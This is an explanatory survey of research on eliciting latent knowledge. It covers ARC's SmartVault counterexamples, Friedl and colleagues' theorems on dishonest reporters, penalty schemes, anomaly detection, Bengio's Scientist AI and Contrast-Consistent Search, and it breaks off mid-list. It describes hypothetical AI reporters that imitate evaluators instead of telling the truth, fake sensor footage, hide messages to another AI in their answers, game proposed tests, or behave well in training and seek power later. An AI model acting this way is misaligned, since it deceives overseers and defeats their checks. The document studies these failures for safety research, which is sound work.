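In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered up to $50,000 for a training method that survived all its known counterexamples. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* told entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would have to "open up the black box", meaning that the loss should depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. The announcement also made the counterexamples harsher. Undetectable tampering might have nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind, and no later action might ever reveal it, for example if the vault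 had replaced everything the owner could see or control with a convincing simulation. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC sorted the main proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One common idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations.

### Honesty, truthfulness and the evaluator

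Friedl and colleagues express the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decision and its score. The decision is the reporter's answer. They write Y for the hidden fact in question, D for the answer and o for everything the agent observes. An answer is truthful if D = Y, and honest if

D = the value y that maximises P_A(Y = y | o)

P_A stands for probabilities in the agent's model, which may differ from the true ones. An agent can be honest without being truthful because it lacks information or because it has a bad model of the world. The paper illustrates both cases with football referees. In the first, a referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. In the second, a referee has perfect linesmen but believes that they have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call.

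Honesty and truthfulness coincide when both causes of error are absent (the paper's Theorem 4.1). If what the agent observes always determines the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honest ones. Even the first referee would do best to report his honest opinion if he were later rewarded for every call that a video review showed to be correct.

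Developers usually have no such video review, so the score has to come from an evaluator, which may be a person or some other mechanism. The evaluator's verdict E is its best guess about Y from what it can observe, and the agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always answers with E an evaluation simulator, which is a slightly more general form of the human simulator.

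The methods economists and statisticians use to get people to reveal private information don't help with ELK. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. This works because the bidder already wants the object and receives it after winning. In ELK, training determines what the agent aims for, and the agent should stay honest later, when nobody rewards its answers. Scoring rules for forecasters don't help either, because somebody has to find out what happened before working out the score.

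### What the two theorems prove

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 are about robustly capable agents, which achieve the best possible average score under each of a given set of conditions. Friedl and colleagues call these conditions distributions. The training distributions are the ones developers can use in training, and there are normally many others.

By Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every agent that is robustly capable in training is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, in some training situation, the most probable value of E given the agent's observations differs from the most probable value of Y given those observations.

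To get the best score, the agent has to give the most probable verdict, which by assumption differs from the most probable truth. The proof must also show that the agent believes the truth, since otherwise its answer would be a mistake and not dishonest. For this, Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem that such agents must have learned an accurate causal model. Their result therefore holds under the same conditions as the theorem. It covers almost all environments with one decision and one score, provided that the best policy depends on the distribution and that the answer doesn't change anything else that affects the score. A reporter that trains on recorded footage meets the last condition, but one whose answers already help choose the vault's plans would not.

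The taped photo illustrates which evaluator errors count as learnable. Suppose the agent can always tell when a photo covers the lens, the diamond is gone in all these cases, and the evaluator misses the photo 60 per cent of the time. The false answer "the diamond is there" then scores 0.6 on average and the true answer 0.4, so the best-scoring agent lies. If the evaluator misses only 40 per cent of the photos, in no predictable pattern, the true answer scores 0.6 and the best-scoring agent is honest. Occasional random errors are therefore harmless under this scoring rule, but one recognisable kind of situation in which the evaluator is usually wrong is enough for the theorem to apply.

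The theorem covers only agents that achieve the best possible score, so it doesn't rule out ARC's hope of outweighing a few errors. If training also penalises some feature of the human simulator, it may settle on an honest reporter that is marked wrong on a hundred answers in a million. Such a reporter is not robustly capable in the theorem's sense, because its score is slightly below the best possible.

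Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method does not distinguish among agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The paper's example is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer correctly labels all the training examples but would miss subtle errors in other code. An agent that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say are both perfect on the training data, but they disagree about code with those subtle errors.

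The proof compares two goals an agent could have, which are to give the most probable value of Y and to match E. With a perfect evaluator, the same answers satisfy both goals throughout training, so an agent with either goal gets the best score. A method that may produce any agent with the best score may therefore produce the wrong one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a title that suggests more than the theorem proves. The theorem shows that training "may" fail, without giving a probability. Training may also produce an honest agent, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, the method may output either agent. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost at once from showing that the simulator scores as well as the honest agent. The theorem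 would apply even if gradient descent strongly favoured one of the two, as long as the developers didn't know which.

Each of the three proposals for better data brings more situations into training or makes the evaluator right more often. If the evaluator were never wrong under any conditions, the simulator's answers would always be true and the problem would disappear. In its counterexamples, ARC tries to describe a situation in which the evaluator is still wrong, and by Theorem 5.2, one such situation is enough to lose the guarantee.

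Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside, so the difficulty they prove would remain even if a model's concepts matched ours perfectly. A mismatch also makes honesty hard to define, because the model may have no variable that corresponds to the question.

Neither theorem rules out methods that use the model's internals, since these might distinguish two agents with the same score. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability research as future work but do not propose a method. Christiano and colleagues expected this approach to be hardest where the mismatch is worst. If a human concept corresponds to a function of the model's activations that is even more complicated than the predictor itself, a reporter can easily invent the structure that the researchers hope to find.

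## Penalties meant to favour translation over imitation

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, but they compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would cost the human simulator more. The training program would minimise

total loss = errors on the training questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, the first term is the same for both reporters, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. They tried five penalties in turn and found a counterexample to each.

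### Length and speed

The simplest penalty is on complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a method of inference. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and a reporter that answers a single question needs only a few of those definitions.

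But the human simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room as a set of solid bodies, counting the people in it is easy. If it describes molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer lengthens the definition of a person, until that definition is longer than the whole human simulator. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, whereas people only need to know how the object behaves. Christiano and colleagues admit that the layered example isn't realistic and that physics has a lowest level, but they still think it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

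This counterexample is more general than the one in Christiano's 2020 essay, where BAD was simple because it could reuse the predictor's model of people. Here the simulator can be shorter even if it has to build its own model of people from scratch.

The second penalty is on computation time. The simulator must run inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But the translator's work can also grow with the size of the predictor. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the translator has to consult one in a thousand of them, it makes 10 billion look-ups per question, and inference in a simple enough human model could be faster.

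Inference is not always fast. For example, no realistic amount of computation reveals the contents of a well-encrypted message. Puzzles like this would slow the simulator down, but they help the translator only if the predictor has solved them, and the predictor might not be able to decrypt the message either. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones. Somebody might still design training questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick for a reporter that can read off what happened.

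### The robber who steals only if nobody will notice

The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted footage comes last, so a reporter that needs the finished footage is suspect. The penalty counts all the computation that produced the activations a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation weren't counted, the reporter with the lowest penalty would read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.

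Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips hours later. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also inferred the rip, because what people will believe isn't clear until then.

The counterexample is a more careful robber. He first rigs the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond, and he leaves no clue that he has done so. He then takes the diamond only if he can do it undetected. If he can, he takes it and people wrongly believe it is still there. If he can't, he leaves it and people rightly believe it is still there. What people will believe is therefore settled before the fate of the diamond is:

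| What the predictor has worked out so far | Will the diamond be there? | Will people believe it is there? |
|---|---|---|
| The robber rigs the camera | Not yet settled | Yes |
| He finds that he can steal it undetected, and does | No | Yes |
| The footage shows a diamond | No | Yes |

A dishonest reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. Training will favour this shortcut if it saves computation on some training example without causing a mistake. For instance, the robber in one example might rig the camera and then give up. The diamond is still there, so "yes" is correct, and the shortcut reaches that answer sooner than the direct translator does. When a later robber rigs the camera and steals the diamond, the shortcut still answers "yes", which is now wrong.

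### One predictor, many inputs

The fourth penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor that used those variables for something else. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Developers could measure this difference by searching for other, simpler predictors with which the reporter still gives plausible answers.

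A dishonest reporter can pass this test by memorising the predictor. It simulates people if the predictor matches the memorised one and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising requires extra parameters, but perhaps not many. A simulation of atoms can have a vast number of variables and still be short to describe, because every atom obeys the same laws. The memorised description could then be much shorter than the translation.

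The fifth penalty compares answers across inputs. In one of the report's examples, the SmartVault stops a robber 1 per cent of the time and fakes the footage 1 per cent of the time. Some plans have an innocent-looking property, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. This property raises the chance of faked footage to 49 per cent. People can see the property but don't know what it does. Among plans with this property, the diamond appears safe about half the time.

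When the diamond appears safe, people think it about equally likely that the vault stopped the robber or that somebody faked the footage. They hardly ever suspect both, since either is enough to explain what they see. Across all these plans, a human simulator therefore reports a successful defence 25 per cent of the time and faked footage 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports faked footage 49 per cent of the time, a successful defence 1 per cent of the time and both about 0.5 per cent of the time, as independence predicts. Developers could therefore penalise unexplained negative correlation between the two reports.

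A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers until the correlation disappears. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it by running an enormous predictor many times would take more computation than honest translation. But a model only twice as large as the human one might be enough to reveal most of these errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

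If these methods had to be used on a powerful system at short notice, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and rejecting a plan if any one of them reports tampering. Then only one reporter would have to be honest about any given problem.

### Is the honest translation short?

Most of these counterexamples work only if the translation is longer or slower than a simulation of people. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that the world makes some concepts so useful that people and capable predictors will both arrive at them, and "diamond" is probably one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about when a translation must exist belongs to the same line of research.

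Mathematically, the idea is to take a large number of variables, such as the pixels in every frame of a video, and look for a compact summary that makes most of them roughly independent of one another. The summary has to include a tiny flaw in the diamond that is visible in hundreds of frames, but it can leave out a flicker in two neighbouring frames. The summary depends only on the predictor's probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the predictor represents the world as atoms or as solid objects.

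This could expose some kinds of tampering. If a screen shows a simulated diamond without the flaw, the early frames no longer help to predict that detail in the later ones, and the summary has to represent the two diamonds separately. It would not work against a perfect copy. The summary also mixes information about the diamond with information about the walls and lighting, so a reporter would still have to separate them.

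A predictor that follows individual atoms might never form a concept like "stable clump of atoms", even though it could help. Once a screen blocks the camera, the real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor might stop tracking it. ARC would not count this as a failure, because it asks for knowledge that the predictor has and uses.

ELK assumes that something in the predictor tracks the diamond, so the predictor's concepts must partly overlap with human ones. But two systems can track the same thing in very different ways. Someone could track a footballer with a GPS device, which works because people move continuously, or by reading about his matches and holidays. Both methods reveal where he is, but their steps do not correspond. The overlap therefore guarantees that there is something to translate, but the translation may still be long.

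A more general objection comes from mathematical logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Training a reporter amounts to looking for an interpretation of English in the predictor's activations that makes the labellers' answers true. Such interpretations are easy to find, because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation.

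For example, suppose the labellers have answered ten yes-or-no questions about the diamond, and the predictor has a million units that switch on and off at random. Each unit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so nearly a thousand units will match, and "the diamond is safe" could refer to any of them. With forty questions, probably none would match by accident. But no number of labels rules out a reporter that predicts what people would say and then chooses an interpretation under which that answer is true. This reporter formally translates the predictor's state, but in practice it is another human simulator.

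The objection rules out judging a translation only by its answers. A good translation also has to fit the way the predictor uses its variables, which the editing experiments on Othello-GPT tested. One could also train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who explain small parts of a network first, and follow each concept from the moment it appears in training.

### What the prize contest added

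Abram Demski proposed a test based on such edits in ARC's 2022 contest. A person asks what would have happened if, say, the robber had left the diamond behind. The training program makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to match, then recomputes everything that follows. The person then judges whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible.

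In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass the test. It monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, it simulates a person. If somebody has altered the signal, it interprets the alteration as a coded description of the imagined situation and answers to match. Altering the signal is a smaller change than putting the diamond back, so the test would select it. The Othello experiments avoided this problem because the researchers checked the network's predicted moves instead of relying on a reporter. That check is unavailable if the footage would look the same with or without the diamond.

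Sam Marks suggested that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

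Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For a weak predictor, honest translation may be the simplest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This strategy develops Christiano's earlier hope that weak models might answer straightforwardly. The strategy fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of modelling the world. Even if the new way of modelling contributes little to the predictions at first, an honest reporter needs an entirely new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler.

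A common proposal is to reward reporters for being useful to a second AI system, but a reporter can earn this reward by hiding messages to that system in its answers. It can encode information in its choice of words or, if developers remove that freedom, in its answers to questions whose answers people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for approaches it had already considered. The winning proposals made the dishonest reporter's task harder in several ways, but none works for every predictor.

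### Asking for the usual reason

In 2021 Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year, along with his 50 per cent estimate for a worst-case solution, though his co-authors had different views. The approach they were most excited about, which was also the vaguest, would examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A translator's answers should be consistent because of facts about the predictor, while a simulator's should be consistent because it searches for a consistent story.

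During 2022, ARC turned this into a research programme. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the plan:

1. Collect many cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and its inputs, of why it predicts pictures of a diamond in these cases.
3. When a new plan also leads to pictures of a diamond, check whether the same explanation applies, and reject the plan if it does not.

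For a predictor that simulates physics, the usual explanation for why the diamond keeps appearing on camera might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation fails. Detecting this doesn't require anyone to specify which of the predictor's variables mean "diamond".

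ARC wanted to look for outliers only among the features that explain why the model does well. As the FAR.AI talk *Heuristic Arguments* explains, ordinary outlier detection may instead treat every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others.

A realistic explanation has many parts, and a few of the training cases may involve tampering. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε larger than the share of such cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. A plan fails the test if even one of these sets does not explain its result.

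Suppose that in 90 per cent of the training cases the diamond is safe because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5 per cent it is safe because the locks hold, and in 0.5 per cent somebody has faked the picture. With ε at 1 per cent, an explanation can leave out the faked pictures and still cover 99.5 per cent of the cases, so a plan that relies on faking fails. A plan that relies on the locks passes, because the explanation can't leave them out. A plan that relies on a good but very rare reason would also fail.

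New defences cause a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever defence is as unfamiliar as a faked picture, and the method may reject both. ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the vault stops a robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, just as they do when nobody breaks in. When a robber fakes both readings, the diamond is no longer their common cause. So the method should find where the causes of the two readings usually meet, and check whether they still meet there. ARC put this idea aside until it had a precise definition of an explanation.

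### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explained why he had become sceptical in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (May 2025). He imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which the vault's AI system defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond never leaves the vault, but it is hard to say whether it stayed for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might set off a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations, but he doubts that the disagreement means much while nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

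ARC often studied an easier version with two models, a slow one that people trust and a fast one that normally gives the same answers. An anomaly is an answer from the fast model that the slow model would not have given, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi considers even this hopeless in general. A strong chess network often picks the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but there is no reason to expect the network's activations to correspond to the steps of that search.

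He also examines a newer way to distinguish tampering from honest defence, based on the idea that tampering is fragile. Suppose someone deletes half the actions in a plan and uses the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show. Half of an honest plan may fail to save the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another, whereas half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

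Matolcsi thinks this could be useful but sees several gaps:

- A plan has exponentially many subsets of actions, though he expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- An AI system that hires people to do the tampering may have no half-finished version of its plan.
- If a robber is trying to fake the footage and the vault's system defends every camera, deleting half the defence also produces conflicting pictures. The test would then reject an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

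ARC hoped that the same method would catch a system that behaves well in training and turns against people later. Matolcsi replies that such a system might do both for the same reason, to gain power. These objections show that ARC needed a definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to include new defences and narrow enough to exclude betrayal, which it did not have. They do not prove that the programme must fail.

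### ARC's work in 2026

By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was already changing direction. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes a more specific goal of learning more about a network's outputs than one can by running it on random inputs. Random tests often miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably not find it.

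The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's weights, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, reports a method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The method calculates the statistics of the activations one layer at a time. ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for such networks with random weights.

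A predictor's latent knowledge about diamonds and robbers is part of the structure that training added, so an estimator designed for random weights would miss it. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, partly because a finished network could in theory work in a way that no feasible analysis would reveal. According to the 2026 account, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

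Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". The account's author says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. For now, they are trying to understand why models achieve a low loss, which they need to know before they can tell whether a model has done so for the wrong reason.

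## The Scientist AI predictor: hidden facts written into the training data

ARC's proposals start from a finished predictor and try to attach an honest reporter to it. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others suggested building a predictor that answers questions about hidden facts from the start. Their design, Scientist AI, takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail and argues that it would be accurate and safe. If the design works, the predictor's hidden variables need no separate translation step because they already have English names.

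### Who said it, and whether it is true

A predictor can't treat ordinary text as a list of facts, because people make mistakes and lie. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert all sources into two kinds of record before training. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, which is a true record of a false claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but the data can still record as a fact that somebody said it.

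The claim without its speaker becomes a separate statement, whose truth is a latent fact. The predictor has to use all the records together to estimate the probability that it is true. Users can then ask whether somebody would say X, which gets them roughly what an ordinary language model would predict, or whether X is true, which should get them the predictor's own estimate. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio calls the conversion "truthification".

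It is not always obvious whether a statement should be recorded as a fact or a claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although no single measurement or proof establishes it. Bengio and colleagues treat most scientific theories as claims but let designers enter some scientific statements as facts. A mistake could have serious consequences, because the predictor treats factual records as certain.

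### Three reports about one part

Suppose again that one part in ten is damaged, and let X be the statement "part 12 is damaged". A laboratory and a technician say it is damaged, and the seller says it is undamaged. Their errors are independent.

| Source | Report | Probability of this report if damaged | Probability if sound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Damaged | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
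| Technician | Damaged | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Seller | Sound | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of damage by the three ratios:

odds of X = (0.1 / 0.9) × 19 × 3 × 0.91 ≈ 5.76

P(X) = 5.76 / 6.76 ≈ 0.85

The seller's denial makes little difference because sellers call nearly every part sound. The probability that a second seller with the same habits would call part 12 damaged is only about 9 per cent (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.01). The same predictor should therefore give 85 per cent for the fact (the part is damaged) and about 9 per cent for the statement (the second seller calls it damaged).

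Nobody gives the predictor the probabilities in the table. It has to learn how reliable each source is, for example from cases in which somebody opened a part and recorded the result. A source's reliability is thus another latent fact. Suppose 90 per cent of laboratories are careful and never wrong, while the rest guess at random. This produces the same 0.95 and 0.05 as before. Given the three reports, the probability that this laboratory is careful is 0.81. If it is careful, the part is certainly damaged. If it is careless, its report is worthless, and the other two reports leave the probability of damage at 0.23. The average is again

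P(X) = 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.23 ≈ 0.85

### The Predictor and the Explainer

Scientist AI would answer difficult questions by averaging in this way. Its main component is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, D is the relabelled data, and P₀ is a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. The Predictor can answer directly, or a second model, the Explainer, can first propose relevant hidden statements such as "the laboratory is careful". In the second case, the Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements and of the answer given each of them, and the system averages the results. Users can also read the proposed statements as an explanation of the answer.

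For every training record of someone claiming X, the Explainer must include X itself among the possible causes. The Predictor must then assign X a probability, and training adjusts it according to how well X helps explain the record. Without this rule, the Predictor would be trained on few plain factual statements outside mathematics and science, because most text consists of claims.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn facts instead of just imitating each speaker, because one fact can explain many reports. Suppose two inspectors examine the same parts, half of which are damaged, and each inspector is independently right 90 per cent of the time. Their reports agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that imitates each inspector separately can only give each report a 50 per cent chance of being "damaged", for a loss of 1 bit per report. A model with one hidden fact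 behind both reports can use the first to predict the second, which lowers the average loss on the second to 0.68 bits. The total reduction grows with each further report that the fact helps explain. Facts also constrain one another, since at most one of two contradictory claims can be true, even when the records of who made them are both accurate.

### Assumptions, missing parts and tests

The argument for accuracy rests on several assumptions:

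- The relabelling is correct, so that only true statements enter the data as facts, and nobody has selected the data in order to mislead.
- At least one causal model that the prior allows is correct, and the data eventually reveal everything about it that observations could reveal.
- The causal models that best explain the data give hidden facts a central role.
- The Predictor understands statements as people intend them, or stays uncertain when their meaning is unclear.
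- The training objective is lowest only at the exact Bayesian answer, and training gets close to that answer on the questions users ask.

Bengio and colleagues say their assumptions about hidden facts and about meaning still need testing. They prove that if training gets the Predictor close to the Bayesian answer, it will rarely be overconfident, for example by giving 96 per cent where the Bayesian answer is below 90. The proof is short because the assumption about training already contains most of the conclusion. It compares the Predictor with the Bayesian answer rather than the truth, so misleading data could still produce confident mistakes.

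Most of the system does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling should achieve but give no algorithm for it. They list properties of the training objective but give no complete formula, and they leave to future work how to approximate the Bayesian answer efficiently. They have not trained a Predictor. Because it would not start from an existing language model, a full test requires training a new model on relabelled text. Fine-tuning an existing model could provide early evidence.

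LawZero lists one experiment among its research, on a different question. The experimenters disturbed the activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one sentence, then asked the models which sentence they had been reading when the disturbance occurred. The models often answered with perfect accuracy.

An outside test comes closer to the design. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven existing language models for the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible value of a hidden fact, and the probability of the claim given each value. The hidden fact might be whether a news source is careful, which the models had to infer from its record. Each question was asked separately. A consistent model's direct answer should equal the average of its answers given each value, weighted by the probabilities it assigned to those values, as in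 the calculation for part 12. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and this average in log odds. If a model said 0.75 directly but the average was 0.85, the gap would be 0.64.

Across 90 test items, the mean gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The mean gap was 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Gaps were close to zero on simple items that stated every probability. They were largest when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked parts, reaching 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the gap can be used to identify doubtful answers even when the correct answer is unknown.

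Averaging over the hidden fact did not always give a better answer. When Gemini's two answers differed by more than 0.5, the average was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the average had the larger mean error in these cases. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations make predictions more accurate, although none of these models had been trained to produce consistent probabilities.

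### Does "X is true" mean that X is true?

Consistency alone does not give a statement the right meaning. For most statements, no training record establishes whether they are true, so the variable called "part 12 is damaged" gets its meaning only from the evidence it helps to explain. In the example with two inspectors, the reports would fit just as well if "damaged" meant "undamaged" and both inspectors were wrong 90 per cent of the time.

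A more plausible alternative is a variable that means "what informed people say about X". Suppose all the inspectors look at the same scan, and a harmless shadow on it looks like a crack. Once the scan is known, the actual state of the part doesn't help predict their reports. A variable for what the scan looks like to an expert therefore explains the reports at least as well as a variable for damage, and saves just as many bits. Most text is similar, because what people write depends more directly on their beliefs than on the facts. The human simulator could therefore return, as a variable that represents what people would say about X instead of X itself.

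Bengio and colleagues answer that many kinds of evidence constrain the meaning, which they call semantic anchoring. The words "part 12 is damaged" name the hidden fact and also appear in people's claims about it. The fact has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that imply or contradict it. A variable with a different meaning would fit this evidence less well or need a longer description. For instance, if someone opens the parts and finds that the experts were sometimes wrong, "what experts say" predicts the results less well than actual damage does. Where such evidence is weak, the Predictor should stay uncertain about the meaning. A separate guardrail would then withhold an answer if releasing it seemed likely enough to cause a specified harm.

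This improves on ARC's baseline, in which people supplied all the labels, because measurements can contradict human opinion. But it still relies on easy-to-hard generalisation, from measured statements to statements that nobody can measure. In the SmartVault, the camera's footage is itself a measurement, so if the vault fakes it undetectably, the records fit both "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond appears safe". An ideal Bayesian predictor would take both possibilities into account, but it is unknown whether a trained network would.

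Ordinary language models provide some evidence for the objection. Researchers have found a simple notion of truth in these models' activations, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as agreement with the majority of the training examples. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, divided by the total it gave that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50 per cent.

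When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0 per cent. When the errors followed consistent false rules, models of four sizes scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below 50 to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, so the models did not really favour the truth. In one experiment with a different false rule they did favour it, and the largest model scored 55.6 per cent. If compression favoured the truth, lengthening that rule from 1 stored number to 64 should have raised the score, but the score fell to 51.3 per cent.

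These models had no information about sources and no separate statements about what is true, so the results do not directly test Scientist AI. They do suggest that it would have the most difficulty with errors that many sources share and that are consistent with each other.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved ELK. The Predictor's activations could contain beliefs that never appear in an explanation, and a process hidden in its weights could give coherent explanations but false answers to questions about safety. They argue that serious harm would usually require many coordinated false answers. Predictors that give such answers should be rare, and training has no reason to favour them, because it never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Their safety theorem is

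P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the theorem's value depends on the informal reasons for thinking that both are small.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Their impossibility theorem concerns training methods that do not distinguish between equally successful systems. Bengio and colleagues require an objective with only one best solution, which would remove ties between systems, but the objective can depend only on what somebody has observed. If the observations fit both "damaged" and "experts say damaged", the prior has to favour the right meaning, and nobody has shown that a practical prior would.

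When a listener at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meanings of the hidden variables might drift, a possibility he has arguments against but cannot "completely rule out". He suggested checking whether the Predictor uses statements in the same way as a normal language model. This check could reveal a strange meaning, but a normal language model learns from what people write, so it may not distinguish a fact from what informed people say about it. Bengio and colleagues also propose comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "somebody said X". The most useful comparisons would be cases where informed people were wrong and a later measurement, kept out of the training data, showed their error.

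## Looking for truth in a language model without labels

Scientist AI would require training a new model on relabelled text. Searching an existing language model's activations for what it represents as true would take fewer resources. Human labels are a poor guide for this search because they contain people's mistakes and a human simulator fits them perfectly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced labels with the logical rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They expected few other features in a language model to follow this rule.

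### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last word.
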